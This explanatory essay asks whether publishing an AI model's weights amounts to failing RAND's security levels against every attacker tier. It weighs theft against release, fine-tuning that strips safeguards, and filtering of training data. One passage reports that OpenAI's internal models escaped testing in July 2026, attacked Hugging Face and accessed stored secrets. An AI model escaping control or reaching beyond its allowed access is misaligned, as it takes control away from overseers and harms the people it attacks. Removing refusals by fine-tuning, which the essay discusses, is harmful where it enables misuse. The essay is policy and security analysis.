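# Open-weight release judged by attacker tier: does publishing a model equal losing it to every attacker?

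## What are attacker tiers and security levels for AI models?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. They encode what the model can do, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. The developer has to decide how strongly to protect the weights and whether to publish them for anyone to download (an open-weight release). People who work on protecting weights rank possible thieves by their resources, from a hobbyist with a few spare days to the intelligence services of a major power, and ask which of them a given level of security would stop. Much of the field now uses the ranking in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). We can also apply this ranking to publication because publication, like theft, determines who has the weights.

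### What weights are and what a holder can do with them

A language model uses a very large set of numbers to compute an output from an input, such as a user's question. To train the model, the developer runs it over vast quantities of text and adjusts the numbers until the outputs serve the developer's purpose. Much of the money spent on a model goes into training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The trained numbers are stored in a file, which is terabytes in size for a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its time). Anyone who can reach the file can in principle copy it.

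A thief with the file skips all of that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Holders can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. This takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, according to a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. People use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. They can also use it to weaken or remove safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, such as a trained refusal to help with weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026),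 a research agenda, warns that an adversary could then redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

A customer of a closed model gets much less than someone who has the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with expert advisers from over 30 countries, orders the release options from least to most open. The most restricted models are available only inside the company. Next come models that people use through an app, then models with an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights and can monitor use, cut off a user, or fix a fault for everyone at once. Developers share the weights only at the most open levels. Most models at those levels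 are "open-weight" and not "open source", because the developer withholds the training code and data, and the licence may restrict use, as it does for Meta's Llama models.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer see what users do with the model or stop them. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual misusers, but other copies remain. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this irreversibility and the relative ease of removing safeguards as reasons for countries to manage the misuse of open-weight models together. NTIA notes that users get around the safeguards of closed models too, so an API's advantage there is one of degree, but a closed model's developer can at least respond.

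### Five classes of attacking operation

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research secrets, reprints the definitions unchanged. Each definition describes an approximate upper limit. OC2, for example, covers operations up to roughly what one skilled person could do in several weeks with $10,000.

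| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some professional security knowledge | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
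| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider already has access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
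| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations the most capable states care about most |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, even though the labels mention amateurs and syndicates. A capable hacking group that spends only an afternoon on a target is running an OC2 operation at most. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 effort for a few targets. Whether a developer faces OC5 therefore depends on how much a state wants the developer's model as well as on what that state can do.

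RAND also makes the classes cumulative by definition, so each has all the capacities of the classes below it. This ordering combines funding, expertise, headcount, prior access and infrastructure into one number, but real attackers can be strong in some of these and weak in others. The problem is clearest in OC3, which includes both disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs. A researcher may have little money and modest hacking skill, yet have much better access to the weights than any gang. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap.

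RAND calls the classes thresholds along a continuum, so there are no natural gaps between them. Their budget ceilings rise unevenly, by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100. An operation with a $100,000 budget falls between the ceilings of OC2 and OC3, and in such cases RAND advises picking the class that fits best and adjusting.

### Five security levels to match

A security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to withstand the attacker class with the same number. An SL3 system, for instance, can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND uses weaker wording for SL5, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

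For each level, RAND lists a benchmark set of measures that it considers roughly the minimum, and each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below. Much of SL1 comes with modern cloud platforms and standard security products. SL2 applies industry best practice everywhere, keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and requires outside reviews, but it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 addresses insiders by restricting who may work with the weights and by letting even authorised staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software for critical protections, including limits on how fast data can leave the system, and builds them into hardware instead.

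At SL5, weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except where the model is serving users. SL3 has two independent layers of defence, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

### How RAND arrived at the levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 people: six government national security specialists, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help and a review of the literature, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct routes by which an attacker might get closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories:

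- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the primary security system
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence

The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each class, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Measures against a route belong in the security level that matches the weakest class for which it scored above 1. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer worried only about criminals can ignore them. The team afterward adjusted the benchmarks over several rounds of expert comment, and it acknowledges that the result does not follow mechanically from the scores.

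The lower half of RAND's scale is fairly solid expert judgment, but the upper half is closer to a negotiated compromise. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. Their views converged well on OC1 to OC3 and much less on OC4 and OC5. They also broadly agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but not on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

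The scores are also easy to overinterpret. A high score for OC1 does not mean that an amateur would probably succeed in stealing a frontier model. Each score applies to the most capable actor in the class, attacking a victim with only SL1 protection, the level of an average technology company. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker nearer to the weights, even when several more steps remain.

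Each score also concerns a single operation, so a system that would likely stop any one OC3 operation may still be breached by one of many. RAND's scores are not percentages, but suppose each operation has a 5% chance of success against some developer. The chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If each has a 1% chance, the figure for 100 operations is about 63%.

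The independence assumption probably makes these totals too high. If twenty attackers try the same method, the later attempts add little to the first, and a defender who notices an early failure can fix the weakness behind it. More attackers still raise the total risk, especially in the lower attacker classes, because hobbyists and small-time professionals far outnumber state agencies.

### What developers have reached, and what has leaked

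The security level each developer has reached is not public. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI on protecting model weights, appears to concede this before offering a personal estimate. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most labs at SL2 to SL3, but that is an outside estimate and probably an old one.

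Bengio and colleagues report that some developers promise to secure weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is SL3 in RAND's terms, while others have made no public promise. One policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), borrows its measures from RAND and promises to make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors and "eventually" for states. That promise takes effect only once the company's models prove proficient in certain dangerous areas.

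SL5 is still being developed. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, wants frontier developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. It notes that current commercial AI chips still fall short of the requirements, so a developer could not have reached SL5 at the time just by buying existing products.

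By 2024, RAND had counted at least one and perhaps two irreversible leaks of models that were then among the strongest in existence, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. These findings are consistent if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft. That distinction matters less on RAND's scale, because insiders belong to OC3 and SL3 is meant partly to stop them.

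Some recorded break-ins have stopped short of taking model weights. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of internal testing and attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The same agents entered OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). RAND counts this sort of partial progress toward stealing weights in its scores.

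The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that amateurs haven't stolen a frontier model than that states haven't. An amateur who stole one would probably post it or boast about it. State operations tend to stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

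## Why is publishing weights said to equal failing against the weakest attacker?

Anyone can download the weights of a published model, a hobbyist as easily as an intelligence service. RAND's security levels depend on the strongest class of attacker that a system keeps away from the weights, and a public download page keeps nobody away. A published model therefore seems to belong at the very bottom of the scale, below a closed model whose defences stop only amateurs.

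### The argument in five premises

The argument uses RAND's five classes of attacking operation, OC1 to OC5, as its tiers.

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can use the model outside the developer's safeguards.
2. A security level is the number of the highest tier that the security keeps out.
3. Tiers are cumulative, so security that fails against OC1 fails against all five.
4. A public download keeps no tier out.
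5. Nobody can undo a publication.

The conclusion is that a published model sits below SL1 and stays there.

We can write this in simple notation. Let A(s) be the set of tiers able to take a model that has security level s. Then:

A(s) = {k : k > s}

A(publication) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

At SL3, for instance, A(3) = {4, 5}, which includes only the operations of leading state institutions. At SL1, A(1) = {2, 3, 4, 5}. None of the five levels gives a set containing all five tiers, but s = 0 would. Level 0 is weaker than SL1, which RAND already considers too weak to reliably stop any but the most trivial attackers.

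Premises 2 and 4 are enough to reach "below SL1", because if a download keeps no tier out, there is no highest tier that it keeps out. Premise 3 is why a single number can describe security. If a system stopped criminal gangs but let hobbyists in, its "highest tier kept out" would be misleading. Premise 3 also supports a second argument for the same conclusion, that if an amateur can get the weights, so can every stronger attacker. People who speak of "failing against the weakest attacker" are making this second argument.

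The model's place on the scale matters because the people who get the weights can use them freely and keep them, as premises 1 and 5 state. Neither premise affects where the model falls on the scale.

### Who has made the claim, and how strongly

Nobody appears to have published the full argument, which would place published models at "SL0" or a similar level. Several authors have published parts of it but draw quite different conclusions.

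RAND supplies the scale but doesn't apply it to published models, and it never calls publication a security failure. Its report covers only models whose weights are critical to secure, for example because their capabilities threaten public safety. Once a model is public, RAND writes, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". RAND says only that the decision whether to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it, and it describes the assessment of such risks as a nascent field.

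In a later RAND paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the approaches they propose, and most met none.

The closest wording to this argument is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a single release "exposes a model to every tier at once", because it cannot admit some actors and exclude others. Their tiers are ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors whose resources match a developer's. These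 tiers rank people by what they can do with a model they already have, whereas RAND's rank them by their ability to break in and take one.

Tse and colleagues also draw a much milder conclusion than "below SL1" might suggest. They say that capability thresholds "may need to sit lower" for open-weight models than for closed ones, and that safety work by the open community might allow the thresholds to rise again over time.

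*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument, in which a developer can either restrict a model or release it. If the developer restricts it, each group of actors has some probability of obtaining an adequate substitute by a given date, through theft, independent development or a competitor's release. Immediate release raises that probability to one for every group. The groups include defenders as well as attackers, and Commey warns that the results about access do not by themselves show whether release is preferable.

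*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has the strongest wording, saying it "would be irresponsible" to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Its example is a model with expert knowledge of virology in the hands of "inexpert rogue actors", so the claim concerns the weaker attacker tiers. But its judgment depends on what the model can do. It acknowledges that open weights have clear benefits and objects to a commitment to publish them regardless of the risk.

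In political debate, people more often worry about the strongest attackers. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, reports others' view that open release gives American technology to Chinese and other competitors for free, while closed companies spend heavily to prevent theft. It also points out that Chinese firms can learn a lot from a closed model by training on its outputs.

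Informal writers accept that publishing weights gives everyone access, but they do not always favor a ban. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that open weights remove "the possibility of gatekeeping" and let criminals use AI for crime, but it is neutral on banning them. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the result of release a "free-for-all". It favors open models trailing the frontier by a year or two. If they caught up, it proposes requiring a fixed period in which defenders could use a new model before its weights were released.

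### Do the premises hold?

Premise 1 has strong support from the people who built the scale. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, RAND's lead author on the report, says there is "almost nothing to stop" someone with the weights from abusing the model. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, so removing the trained refusals takes little effort.

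One protection that survives publication is filtering hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained this way resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched after training. But a user who finds the missing information elsewhere can still supply it to the model.

The word "can" in premise 1 is safest read as a claim about what the developer can no longer prevent. Publication ends the developer's control over every holder, but it doesn't give every holder the means to use the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that barriers may remain, including expertise and the cost of computing. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries strip out default safeguards, while the same safeguards may still deter casual misuse. But a hobbyist who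 can't remove them may not have to, because a more skilled team can publish a modified version for others to download.

Premise 2 simplifies RAND's definitions. RAND says that a system at a given level "can likely thwart" the matching tier, but the sets in the notation treat each tier as either stopped or not. In practice, an amateur might get past SL1, and a state operation might fail against SL3. Publication involves no such uncertainty. It is more extreme than a slightly worse SL1, because an attacker still has to find and break into even a badly protected server.

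The other simplification is that the argument assigns a level to a model, while RAND's levels describe systems. A developer could publish a model's weights while keeping its own servers at SL3. Those servers would still resist criminal syndicates, but the syndicates would have no reason to attack them for that model. The model's level therefore has to be the lowest level of any place that holds a copy. This is a reasonable extension of RAND's approach. RAND lists less secure extra copies as an attack route, and its SL1 benchmark starts by requiring that sensitive data remain internal. A developer deliberately breaks that requirement by offering the weights for public download.

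The word "deliberately" conflicts with "failing", because a security failure implies that someone meant to keep the weights private. If a developer publishes a small translation model that poses no danger, the model is rated zero in this notation, even though the developer has not failed to protect anything. RAND's scope statement suggests that "not applicable" would be a better label than "below SL1", because RAND would first ask whether anyone needs to control access to the model and only then choose a level.

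Nevo likewise says the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model was not a major event for security, because Meta was giving the weights to nearly anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway.

Premise 3 is true by definition on RAND's scale. It fits real attackers less well, especially insiders, but the argument doesn't need it for an open download, because attackers at every tier can use the same link without special access, money or skill.

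Whether premise 4 holds depends on the kind of release. It plainly holds for an unrestricted download, but some developers ask users to apply or restrict who may have the weights. Kapoor and colleagues consider such limits hard to enforce and cite the first Llama model, whose weights spread even though Meta had restricted access. Premise 3 applies again here, because once one approved user posts a copy, attackers in every tier can get it.

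Nevo gives a calculation about employees that applies equally to the recipients of a restricted release. Suppose a developer is 98% confident that each of 50 people with full access won't leak the weights. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. With five such people, the chance of no leak is about 90%. A small group of vetted recipients can therefore keep some tiers of attacker out for a while, and it would be wrong to rate such a release at zero from the first day.

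Almost no one disputes premise 5. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that no one can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of all the copies of a downloaded model, or ensure that every copy receives a safety update. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes everything a developer does before release more important. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release.

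Premise 5 leaves open whether the danger lasts as long as the copies do. Better models will overtake a published one, which reduces its commercial and strategic value. But Nevo argues that the risk of misuse remains, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. Defences may improve in the meantime, so the risk could fall even though the copies are permanent.

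### From access to harm

The premises therefore support a conclusion about access: if a developer publishes a model without restrictions, all five tiers can obtain the weights, and the developer cannot take them back. This isn't yet a reason to keep the model closed. To get there, the argument needs at least four more premises:

6. Some of the people who gain access are able to misuse the model and want to.
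7. The model lets them do harm that they could not do with other models and tools.
8. Defenders cannot prevent or absorb enough of this harm, even if they have the model too.
9. The remaining harm outweighs the benefits of publishing.

RAND's scale cannot supply premises 8 and 9, because it covers only attackers. All five members of A(publication) are attackers, but publication also gives the weights to researchers, companies and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software. Judging a release by the security scale alone therefore accounts for everyone it might arm but leaves out the people it might help.

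Kapoor and colleagues set out what an argument for premises 7 and 8 would have to contain. An analyst should:

- name the threat and the attackers, including their resources
- establish the existing risk without open models
- establish the existing defences
- show what open models add
- ask how easily defences could adapt
- state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six had not shown that open models increase risk, though they may still be right about the danger.

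Their own two worked examples show that knowing anyone can download a model's weights tells you little about how much risk the model adds. The weights were available to anyone in both cases, but the judgments differed. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI as well. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the added risk considerable and the defences weak. The judgment on vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and should not be applied to current models, which are far better at hacking.

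The first *International AI Safety Report* describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by this marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues' framework still does not reach premise 9. They acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks and leaves out the downsides of not releasing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* moves from access to a verdict on release only for models that can create weapons of mass destruction. For such models, premise 7 is much easier to defend, and the possible harm is so large that few benefits could outweigh it. The argument then depends mainly on whether a particular model has that capability when people without expertise use it.

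*Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts the access claim but declines to support a ban, mostly because of doubts about premises 6 and 8. It argues that most would-be bioterrorists are bad at it, and that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. It expects AI to make attackers slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, so governments would see a small disaster first and react. The main weakness of this reasoning, which the essay concedes, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that no small attack may occur in time to serve as a warning. The essay's neutrality is also partly tactical, because it expects that a campaign for a ban now would use up political capital and fail.

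Commey's model brings several of these premises into one comparison. Let qᵢ be the useful capability that the model gives to group i, and let aᵢ be the probability that the group would have had a substitute by some chosen date anyway. The expected capability that release adds for that group is:

ΔCᵢ = qᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

The planner then compares the gain to defenders with the gain to attackers and the cost of being unable to recall the weights:

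φ_D ΔC_D against φ_S ΔC_S + φ_O ΔC_O + I

D stands for defenders, S for sophisticated adversaries and O for opportunistic ones. Each φ converts a unit of capability into protection or harm, and I is the penalty for irreversibility. Different values can give opposite answers.

Release gives all five tiers access, but it adds more for attackers who were unlikely to get an equivalent model otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the release a state agency has a 90% chance of obtaining an equivalent model by the chosen date and a hobbyist has a 5% chance. Release raises the agency's chance by 10 percentage points and the hobbyist's by 95. If the model would be equally useful to both, the hobbyist gains 9.5 times as much. This assumes the hobbyist can use the weights on the day they appear. Commey treats getting the weights and using them effectively as separate events, with a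 possible delay between them.

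## How does publishing a model differ from having it stolen?

Theft and publication both let someone outside the company run the weights without the developer's monitoring, and in both cases the developer can't get the copies back. They differ in how many people end up with the model, what everyone else knows about it, what defenders receive, and which version gets out.

### How many people get the weights

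The set A(s) contains the tiers able to take a model, but it doesn't measure how many attackers will hold it. If a developer doesn't meet even SL1, attackers from all five tiers could break in, but an attacker still has to target that developer, succeed, and decide what to do with the file. An intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model secret, because sharing it would give up an advantage and alert the victim.

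Anyone can download a published model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from a single site. This is not a count of people, and the great majority of the downloads are presumably harmless, but no secret theft spreads a model that widely.

People who download a published model also share copies with the safeguards removed, which a thief who wants to keep the model secret won't do. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Some of the weakening is accidental, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less likely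 to refuse harmful requests.

The developer keeps more control after a theft than after a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If someone had stolen the new version's weights, OpenAI could still have done this, and only the thief would have kept the faulty model. If OpenAI had released the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept it.

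In this respect, publication is worse than failing at SL1. The difference disappears if the thief posts the weights online, because they are then public. Amateurs and disgruntled employees seem more likely to do that than spies, so publication is more like theft by a weak attacker than by a strong one.

If a developer's greatest fear is misuse by an authoritarian government, theft by one state does nearly as much damage as publication. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that his main concern is such a government building more powerful AI than America's and using it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He considers it irrelevant whether that model has open weights, and suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's military and its security ministry. A model stolen in secret could serve the same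 purposes.

### What everyone else knows

A release is public, so defenders can examine the model as soon as attackers can. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in mid-2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated it together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they found it well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive tasks.

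In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed quotes the institutes' conclusion that Kimi K3 could by itself attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A company with a neglected server can act on that warning.

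After a secret theft, the same company would have less information. It might know what the stolen model can do, because government institutes test closed models too, but it would not know that an attacker has the model and can use it without refusals or monitoring.

A developer can also give notice before it publishes the weights. Moonshot released a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. That gave outsiders up to twelve days to test the model first, which is long enough to patch a server but not to develop a vaccine. Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing it.

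This openness does not reveal who is using the model. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, left open whether the agent ran on a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open one. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models five days later. Its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally.

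A developer cannot see an attacker running its model on private machines, whether the model was published or stolen. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as monitoring the modified versions that people post publicly and looking for similar abuse on closed models. A careful thief posts nothing, so the first of these signals would be missing after a theft. Publication therefore gives defenders a better idea of what they may face, but little help in identifying their attackers.

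### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

A secret theft gives the model to one attacker, while publication gives it to attackers and defenders alike, so the effect of publishing depends on which side can do more with it. The American AI industry argued about this publicly in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering measures against open models.

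On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Google and OpenAI signed a little later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

The signatories concede that a release puts the weights beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They warn that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They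 compare open models to open-source software, where transparency has sometimes proved safer than secrecy.

The comparison with open-source software is limited. Users install volunteers' fixes to a program because the fixes protect them, but an attacker keeps the old copy of a model when its developer fixes it to refuse dangerous requests. Public scrutiny can improve the next model and the software that defenders run, but it doesn't stop anyone who holds the current model from misusing it.

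Amodei replied a few days later. He opposed a ban on open models, called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed that they widen access and can strengthen competition. He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The opposite seemed "at least as likely" to him.

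He gave an example from biology, in which a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed COVID-19 vaccines into use. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, so that people would settle such questions with evidence.

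Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics accused it of using safety to protect that business. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. These interests are a reason to look closely at the arguments, but they don't determine which side is right.

The two sides contradict each other less than it seems, because the letter's case for defenders is about cybersecurity and Amodei's counterexample is about biology. In software, the owner of a system can use the same model as the attacker to find a vulnerability, and can sometimes fix it within days. In biology, a model might help design a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and having the weights does little to speed up those steps. The important factor in each field is how long a defence takes once defenders know what they need.

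Defenders don't automatically win in cybersecurity either. Tse and colleagues say the outcome depends on whether defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure older systems that get little attention. That is plausible if someone maintains the system, but if nobody does, an attacker with the model may be the first to examine it.

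In the Hugging Face break-in, an open model helped the defender when closed models did not. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent and first tried to reconstruct what had happened using frontier models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials mentioned in the log on the company's systems.

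Hugging Face couldn't have used GLM-5.2 if it had been a closed model that one spy agency had stolen. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs describes a similar difficulty to the company's. He says he still uses an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly block legitimate analysis of attacks.

But developers can also help such defenders without publishing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted security teams access to their most capable hacking models. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the break-in. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, although it would have had to send sensitive data to an outside company. These programmes help only defenders who apply before the emergency and whom the provider accepts, while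 anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, cited the case as a reason to stop limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models do not refuse, Fortune (2026) reports. Relaxing the limits for every customer would also help attackers who use the American models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

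The case is limited evidence about which side gains more from open weights. Hugging Face hosts open models and signed the July letter, so it is an interested party, and it is also unusually good at running such models. The attacker was a set of closed models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for a test. The case therefore shows that open weights helped a defender, but it doesn't show how much attackers gain from them.

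### Which version gets out

A publisher chooses which version of a model to release and can try to remove dangerous knowledge first, while a thief may take the strongest model on a developer's servers, even one that customers never see. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face are an example of what a thief might find. All of them had weakened refusals, and one was an internal research prototype more capable than anything OpenAI had released. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

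The value of that choice depends on whether the removal lasts. Developers have tried to erase knowledge from finished models, a method called "unlearning", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing the safeguards unlocks more dangerous capability in larger models.

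Protection from filtering the training data lasts much longer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They used a list of terms to flag documents about biology that could be used for weapons. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a second AI model to keep some of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

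The researchers then tested the models with questions on topics related to biological weapons, chosen so that the answers were not themselves dangerous. The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. To see whether this gap would last, the researchers trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text also quickly broke the added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

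This is strong evidence that filtering outlasts other safeguards, but it doesn't make a model permanently safe. The models were small by current standards, and each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two chips. Well-funded attackers could try for much longer. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. Filtering therefore works like a security level, because it increases the resources needed to get the dangerous capability and stops attackers who don't have them.

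O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of their defences withstood further training combined with documents that supplied the missing information. But they note that anyone who can find such documents could also read them without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

Newer methods may make unwanted knowledge even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also suppressed the unwanted knowledge during training, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In a model with a billion weights, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone.

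Another approach is to confine a capability to a removable module. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compares a model's outputs with such a module switched on and with it removed. A developer could publish the model without the module and keep the complete version for trusted users, but a thief who got into the servers could take the complete version.

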